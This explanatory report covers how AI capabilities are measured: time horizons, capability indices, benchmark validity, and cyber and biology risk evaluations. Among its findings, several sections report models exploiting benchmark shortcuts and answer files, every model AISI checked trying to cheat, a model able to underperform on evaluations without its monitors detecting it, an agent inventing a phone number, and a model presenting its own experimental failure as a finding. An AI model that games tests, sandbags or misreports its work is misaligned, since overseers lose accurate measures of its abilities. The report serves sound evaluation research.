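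A 50% success rate can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could retry a task from the second group many times without success. The time horizon doesn't show which tasks those are or what they have in common, much as DQN's median score didn't show its failure on Montezuma's Revenge.

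Many uses need far more than 80% reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. That number is only an illustration, since the curve's shape is a guess that far from the 50% mark, but it shows that a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

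*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, argues that even the 80% figures are about ten times too high. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. But tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

### The newest figures and how firm they are

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart suggested for leading models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 forum post, gives two reasons for the uncertainty. METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they take humans instead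 of measuring it. The model had also completed so much of the suite that few tasks were left to show where it fails. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update from METR that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

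The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the effect of treating the human times as exactly known, as METR does. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the models' intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a figure of 12 hours could become 5 or 28. None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%, because they shifted all the models' horizons in roughly the same way. The paper did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, it would have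 understated the length of those tasks in particular, which could change the doubling time.

A doubling of the time horizon also represents different amounts of progress at different horizon lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

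Changing the tasks can also widen the measured gaps between models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured with both its original suite and a larger one. A tenfold gap between two models on the original suite corresponded to about a 16-fold gap on the larger one, though with only seven models the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 25. Costa also collected 71 quantitative findings that forecasters might use, and 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so any fault in METR's tasks would affect most of that evidence.

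### Other fields and messier work

A two-hour horizon measured on METR's tasks applies only to similar tasks. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so one model might manage hours of work in one field and minutes in another.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. Each has full instructions and a definite test of success, and the people whose times set the human baseline had little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows a project could do the same work faster. The 2025 paper found that models did worse on messier tasks, and later METR work found that models scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

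The November update tested this more directly, with tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Training may widen this gap. Models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. METR's original tasks also had to be checkable by a program, so its headline figure came mostly from the kind of work that current training improves most. A horizon of a week is strong evidence that a model can do long, checkable software tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a good research direction, because nobody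 may know for months whether the choice was good.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch's index addresses a different problem, which is that no benchmark stays useful for long. Two strong models may both get nearly full marks on an easy test, while two weak ones both score zero on a hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised a way to place all the models and all the benchmarks on one scale. Their formula resembles METR's curve:

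score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the benchmark should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%.

Ho and colleagues searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but overlap between benchmarks makes it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose an old model took an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model took only a hard one. A third model that took the medium and hard benchmarks makes the other two comparable, because its scores show how much harder the hard benchmark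 is than the medium one.

The units are arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every α would fit the scores equally well. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public index uses the same approach with larger numbers.

### When abilities do not rise together

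The formula gives each model a single capability figure covering all subjects. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model's abilities, and say they assumed one for simplicity. In an invented example of the drawback, two models take a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark, both with difficulty D = 0 and α = 1.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Best-fitting C | Score the index predicts on each |
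|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 88% | 50% | 0.8 | 69% |
| Model Q | 50% | 88% | 0.8 | 69% |

The models tie, and each of the four predictions is off by 19 points. As with the duplicate maze game, adding similar mathematics benchmarks would put P ahead even though neither model had changed.

Real models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

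By late 2026, Epoch was publishing separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. An evaluator looking for the model most able to write malicious software would have reason to start with Fable, even though the overall index ranks it lower.

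Researchers often call such uneven abilities "jagged". Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) stated that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions yet struggle with seemingly simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. The gaps have since moved. In November, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) described Anthropic's newest model as often working at an expert's level but still well behind people in some important parts of many tasks. Mollick found that simple errors and hallucinations no longer accounted for the unevenness, which made it harder to describe. It is presumably also harder to test for, since evaluators can't rely on a list of well-known easy questions.

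### The case for a single scale

The best argument for an index is that benchmark scores tend to rise together, so one number per model can predict individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Their capability figures also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which the team had not used to build the scale. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, reasonably close to METR's 2 hours 17 minutes.

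Long-run trends also need a common scale. The tests that challenged models in 2023 can't separate those of 2026, so a table of separate benchmark results can't directly show whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and showed that their method could detect a sudden acceleration. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, relied partly on a trend of this kind. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

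But "twice as fast" assumes that each unit on the scale represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI meets this condition. One more degree Celsius is the same increase at any temperature, but nobody has shown that a gain of five index points means the same at 140 as at 160. The spacing between scores depends on the formula the researchers chose. Costa illustrates this with six models tested on two versions of a general-knowledge test. One common way of transforming the scores made the gaps between models about the same size on both versions, while another made them twice as large on the newer version.

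The correlations are also less helpful than they look for choosing between current models. Ho and colleagues' data cover several years, and models improved at almost everything in that time, so any reasonable measure would rank a 2025 model above a 2023 one. But two models released in the same month may differ mainly in ways that the index averages out.

### Two tied models on real work

Epoch's own researchers found a large difference of this sort. They collected tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded AI models' work on them against the standard they expect of employees. A model's score is the share of requirements its work meets, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task.

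*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a first-round average of 65% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. It warned against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The same mistake by a human employee would have made the experiment worse than useless, because a reader might believe the finding.

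The second round came out on 17 November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model scored 17 points higher than its predecessor, while OpenAI's did not improve.

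A model can have a higher average score than another and still finish fewer tasks. A model that meets eight of ten requirements on every task averages 80% but finishes none of them. One that meets all ten on half the tasks and three on the rest averages 65%, yet an employer could hand it half the work. Fable's higher average probably means that a human colleague would have less to correct, but it doesn't show that Fable can replace that colleague.

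The zero covers only tasks that models had not yet mastered. Before the first round, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The employee standard is also demanding, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. An employer with different work and a different house style might find a smaller or larger gap between the models.

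The models in Hong's study showed weaknesses similar to those in METR's judgment tasks. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let models grade tasks like these.

Choosing different tasks can reverse the ranking of models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Yet in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark, call the model bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect advanced models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. This choice is sensible for their purpose, but a model's rank depends on it.

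### Shortcuts and faulty graders

Benchmark scores can also be too high because a model finds an easier way to earn them. The Brute did this on Atari by replaying memorised sequences of actions. Today's models have many more opportunities to find shortcuts, because evaluators let them read files, run programs and search the web.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a protocol valid if a model can succeed only by using the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. To show that a score is misleading, they look for three things:

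1. The protocol exposes a shortcut, such as a published solution, a readable answer file or a grader that the model can alter.
2. The model uses it.
3. The grader gives credit for the result.

If a model opens a hidden answer file but the contents don't affect its work, its score is still sound. If it copies the answers but the grader gives no credit for them, the copying hasn't inflated its score. A faulty grader can also reward invalid work by a model that wasn't looking for a shortcut.

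In one example, the task was to discover a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best known solution, with 60 comparisons, was public. The model submitted it and received full marks, but the record of its work contained no search for a network. The answer was correct and broke no rule, but the score is not evidence that the model can discover such a network.

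Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. They used a language model to propose findings, then checked each one against the logs, the submitted work and the grader's output. They found that models had exploited exposed shortcuts in 67.0% of the records from FrontierScience, a science benchmark, and on 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, which includes the sorting problem.

The researchers measured the effect of a shortcut by subtracting a model's score without it from its score with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In five paired cases, the difference ranged from about 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 means that the model got full marks with the shortcut and zero without it. These cases show that a single fault can account for an entire score. They don't show how inflated benchmark scores are in general, because they include only cases in which the researchers had found a problem and had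 a second score for comparison.

An inflated score raises a capability index just as a genuine one would. METR checks for inflated scores before estimating a model's time horizon. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary. This is one reason an evaluation that could in theory take a day usually takes METR at least one or two weeks.

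Whether a shortcut matters also depends on the claim being tested. A model that looks up a published solution has not shown that it can invent one, but someone misusing the model may need only the solution, and could look it up the same way. A real target, however, would not contain an answer file left behind by the evaluators. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore have to ask whether each shortcut would still work outside the test.

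## Cyberattack evaluations: single tasks and whole attacks

Evaluators use two main kinds of test to find out whether an AI model could carry out a cyberattack. One is a set of separate security puzzles, which they usually summarise with a solve rate. The other is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must complete a whole attack. A model can solve most of the puzzles and still fail on the range, because a single step it can't do is enough to stop an attack.

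Most of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

### Separate puzzles

AISI's puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks. Each one contains a hidden piece of text, the flag, which the model is supposed to reach by finding and exploiting a weakness in a small, self-contained system. (Models don't always keep to this. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models that AISI checked tried to get around the rules.)

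AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses 70 tasks. It classes 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. A model could fail every expert task and still solve 89% of the set, so it matters that AISI also reports results by level.

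The puzzles are now nearly too easy for the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each of these would take an expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

### Whole attacks

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

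Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles and completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If every step on the range were as hard as an expert puzzle and the model had one try at each, it would complete all 32 about once in 24,000 attempts. Most of the steps must be much easier than the puzzles, or the model must often recover from its mistakes.

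These are the results that AISI published between April and July, including some from a joint assessment with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI):

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 |
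| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models, July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The average step reached is also an aggregate score. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its attempts reached step 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 are one step apart on average, but of the two, only Kimi K3 took over the network.

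Ten attempts also give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. After three completions in ten, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%, and after six, between 26% and 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore have scored higher partly by luck. But it was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview had failed there, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. As with Montezuma's Revenge, a score of zero did not show which ability was missing.

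Puzzles and ranges can also give different estimates of how far one group of models is behind another. AISI compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, with earlier models available only through their developers. On the puzzles, it matched models released four months earlier, but on The Last Ones it matched one released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it couldn't do the next step or because it couldn't sustain such a long task.

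### Partial credit

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has features of both kinds of test. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for each stage on the way to full control of the target. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

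The 32% is a fair measure of progress, but not of the chance that an attack succeeds. Partial progress might still be useful to a skilled human who could finish the attack. The assessment based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on this benchmark alone, but used several benchmarks for the other models.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills too. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but was still substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Opus 5's improvement is useful to defenders, who mostly need to find flaws so they can fix them. An attacker needs both skills, so an average of the two scores would overstate how much Opus 5 could help an attacker.

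The choice of average hardly matters when one model does at least as well as another on every test, because any sensible average will rank it at least as high. For example, Anthropic found that its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal set of cyber evaluations.

### The arithmetic of steps and routes

Suppose that an attack requires five steps, and that a model has a 90% chance of success on four of them and a 2% chance on the other. The mean is 72.4%. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chances at another, the probability of completing the attack is the product:

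0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.013, or 1.3%

Now suppose a model can get into a network by any one of five separate routes. A model with a 60% chance on one route and no chance on the others has a mean success rate of 12%, but it gets in 60% of the time. The table adds two models with the same means spread evenly across the routes.

| Chances on the five parts | Mean | Success if all five are needed | Success if any one is enough |
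|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 2% | 72.4% | 1.3% | over 99.9% |
| 72.4% on each | 72.4% | 20% | 99.8% |
| 60%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 12% | 0% | 60% |
| 12% on each | 12% | 0.002% | 47% |

With the same mean of 72.4%, the chance of completing the attack can be 1.3% or 20%, so an evaluator can't work it out from the mean alone. The evaluator also needs to know whether the parts are steps, which are all required, or routes, any one of which is enough. OpenAI treats two abilities as routes when it rates a model's cyber skills, since either is enough for "Critical", its highest level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

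A 1.3% chance is also less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.0131)¹⁰⁰ = 0.73, or 73%

Attempts can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, an attempt at a puzzle cost about $10 on average, even with a generous computing budget. If an attempt at the five-step attack cost the same, 100 attempts would cost $1,000. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, suggests reporting the cost per success: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For the five-step attack, that would be about $760.

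In 2026, AISI had several models search for weaknesses in its own research platform. One model found a five-step attack of this sort, a chain of independent steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The model found it for under £150 in computing costs, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### Where independence fails

The 73% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they won't be. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt. Similarly, a model with a 2% success rate on the hard step may always succeed against 2% of targets and never against the rest. In that case, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts against a single target succeeds is only about 2%. Testing many targets once each can't reveal this, so evaluators have to run the same task several times.

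Failed attempts can also alert the defenders. If each failure gives them a 5% chance of noticing the attacker and shutting it out, the chance of success within 100 attempts falls from 73% to about 21%. AISI's ranges don't capture this effect, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

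Dependence between steps can make the whole attack more likely to succeed. In the table row where each of the five steps has a 72.4% chance of success, the chance of completing the attack is 20% if the steps are independent. If all five rely on the same skill, so that an attempt that succeeds at one succeeds at all of them, the chance is 72.4%. A model may also learn something at one step that makes the next one easier.

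Routes also often depend on one another. A single software update might close several of them, so having five routes may be little better than having one.

### How much the computing budget matters

A model may score low only because the evaluators stopped too soon. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. In recent cyber tests, one of its most important parts has been the token budget, which limits how many tokens, or small chunks of text, the model can read and write as it works.

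AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. By AISI's estimate, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little more than 5 percentage points per doubling.

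The budget matters even more for whole attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, however many attempts each model made. A single attempt of 100 million tokens uses as much computing as ten of those short attempts and has a chance of finishing.

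Small token budgets also distort comparisons between models. For the leading models, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon on security tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the measured rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher with the larger budget. The token limit therefore had a large effect on the measured trend, whereas errors in human task times had barely changed METR's estimate of how fast horizons double.

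How much extra computing helps depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven benchmarks. On AISI's puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving early, and on one software benchmark, nearly doubling the usual budget raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works.

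Refusals can lower a score as well. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their developers' outer safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task would appear unable to do it. The results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some puzzles, AISI asked again until it complied.

A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without OpenAI's monitoring detecting it. A low score could therefore be deliberate even if the monitoring detects nothing. However, the model did this in tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, so the finding does not show that it would underperform unprompted.

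### Counting the best of many attempts

Repeated submissions raise scores and change what the scores mean. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt on five of the benchmarks and counted an attempt as successful if any answer was right. On a set of difficult academic questions, resubmitting added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they were not. Solve rates were lower on most of the benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted.

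The fairness of such scoring in a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on the feedback a real attacker would get. An attacker with a private copy of the target software can try an exploit, see it fail and try again without anyone knowing, but every attempt against a live network risks discovery.

McFadyen and colleagues also recorded whether a model solved a task in at least two of five attempts, to avoid counting lucky solves. If a model had a 2% chance of solving each of 71 tasks on any one attempt, then in five attempts at each it would solve about seven tasks at least once, but probably none twice. The stricter rule is sensible for measuring what a model does reliably, but it would be a poor measure of danger because it excludes rare successes that a patient attacker could obtain.

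Picking the best result across models can also produce a score higher than any single model would achieve. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving a problem. If researchers run each model once and keep the better result, they will record a success 75% of the time. That figure is accurate for someone who can run both models and recognise which answer works, but it is 25 percentage points too high for either model alone.

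Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, studied 21 models on 16 general benchmarks. Choosing the best answers from several models and runs cut the error rate by 82% compared with the top single model on each benchmark, assuming a judge that never made mistakes and cost nothing. They also found that researchers overstate accuracy by up to 8.7% when they choose the best model for each question from a few noisy runs and then report the scores from those same runs. Agent57's published Atari scores had a similar bias, since they were the highest values reached during training.

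### Open-world evaluations

A large automated test may not be the best way to find out the most that a model could do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for also testing models on a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world. People may help the model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Evaluators closely read the record of the model's work instead of calculating a score.

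Their argument depends on the difference between a model's average performance and its upper bound. Estimating how often a model succeeds takes many attempts, so evaluators have to limit the resources used on each one and grade it automatically. A single success is enough to show that a model can do a task at all, so they can put far more money and effort into each attempt. Something that a model can do only with help and a large budget this year may be easy for it next year, and governments and companies would benefit from the warning.

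In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, and needed only one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. They also found in the record that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass or fail result would not have revealed.

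Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. Other researchers may not be able to repeat a trial exactly, because the internet changes and the agent may find a solution that someone has since posted. A handful of trials is too few to rank models, since one model's results may vary more from trial to trial than the models differ from each other. Researchers also can't infer much about a typical attempt from a single success.

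Human help can make a model look far more capable than it is alone. In the five-step example, if a person takes over the step that the model completes 2% of the time, the chance of finishing the attack rises from 1.3% to 66%. The higher figure applies to a skilled attacker who can do that step, and the lower one to an unskilled attacker or a model acting without human direction. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators document every intervention and, where they can afford it, report success rates at a given budget alongside the best result.

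OpenAI's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows why those details matter. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that benchmark were already public and the model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by human experts, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

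OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Both abilities that define this level require the model to work with little or no human guidance, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much the experts had guided Astra.

Irregular also tested Astra and reached a more limited conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two findings may be compatible, since the targets and the amount of human help could have differed. Irregular also found that Astra's overall cyber ability was sharply higher than its predecessor's, but its evasion score was almost the same, at 52% compared with 51%. If evasion means avoiding detection, it matters much more on a real network than on a test range without defenders.

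## Biological-risk evaluations: question scores and laboratory trials

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated computer network from start to finish, but they can't ask volunteers to try to make a biological weapon, so they rely on safer substitutes. One is to compare the model's answers to written questions with experts' answers. Another is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources. Researchers have measured uplift on written questions and in a lab with harmless materials. For the models of mid-2025, the question scores were alarming, but the lab results didn't raise the same alarm.

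### The Virology Capabilities Test

Early biology tests mostly used multiple-choice questions about facts, so their scores were weak evidence of whether a model could help someone with lab work. In 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which focuses on practical problems such as working out why an experiment failed.

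OpenAI uses the test in its own evaluations, with 322 questions that virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question describes a lab scenario, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

A random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of getting a six-statement question right. The strict scoring also magnifies differences in skill. Assuming independent errors, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would get about 23% of six-statement questions right, while someone who does so 91% of the time would get about 57%.

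Those two figures are close to the real scores of experts and of a recent model. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio measured 57.8% on a pre-release version, excluding the questions the model refused. It had never recorded a higher score. A model can therefore score two and a half times as high as the experts while being only moderately better at judging a single statement.

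The expert baseline depends on who answers which questions. A virologist who specializes in one group of viruses may know little about the methods used for another, so experts answering outside their specialties would set too low a standard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of 2025 outperformed 94% of the experts even on questions in their own sub-areas.

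The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except AI models and colleagues. In a real lab, a virologist with a failed experiment would usually ask a colleague and could spend days on the problem. Like the Atari tester's two hours of practice, the baseline is reasonable as long as readers know it represents a specialist working alone for up to half an hour.

### Novices answering questions with a model's help

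A high score shows that a model can answer questions written by experts. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people without that expertise could get similar answers from models. Ten people with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered questions from several biology tests. They alternated between using only the internet and using it alongside leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

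| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices with models beat the experts on both tests, though the novices had up to 90 minutes per question. On a third test, of general molecular biology, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

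Across all the tasks in the study, accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, a large gain of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. Even before any lab work, then, users can fail to benefit from some of a model's ability because they ask the wrong thing or reject a good answer.

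In one long design task, novices with models did no better than novices without them. The researchers had given every participant the paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, which was in finding that paper. They had also mistakenly left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in a physical lab in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters switched off.

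Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) succeeded. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models lowering the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

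Intermediate results were somewhat better for the models:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, it was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).
- The model group finished that task about six days earlier.
- Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group completed each step but one.
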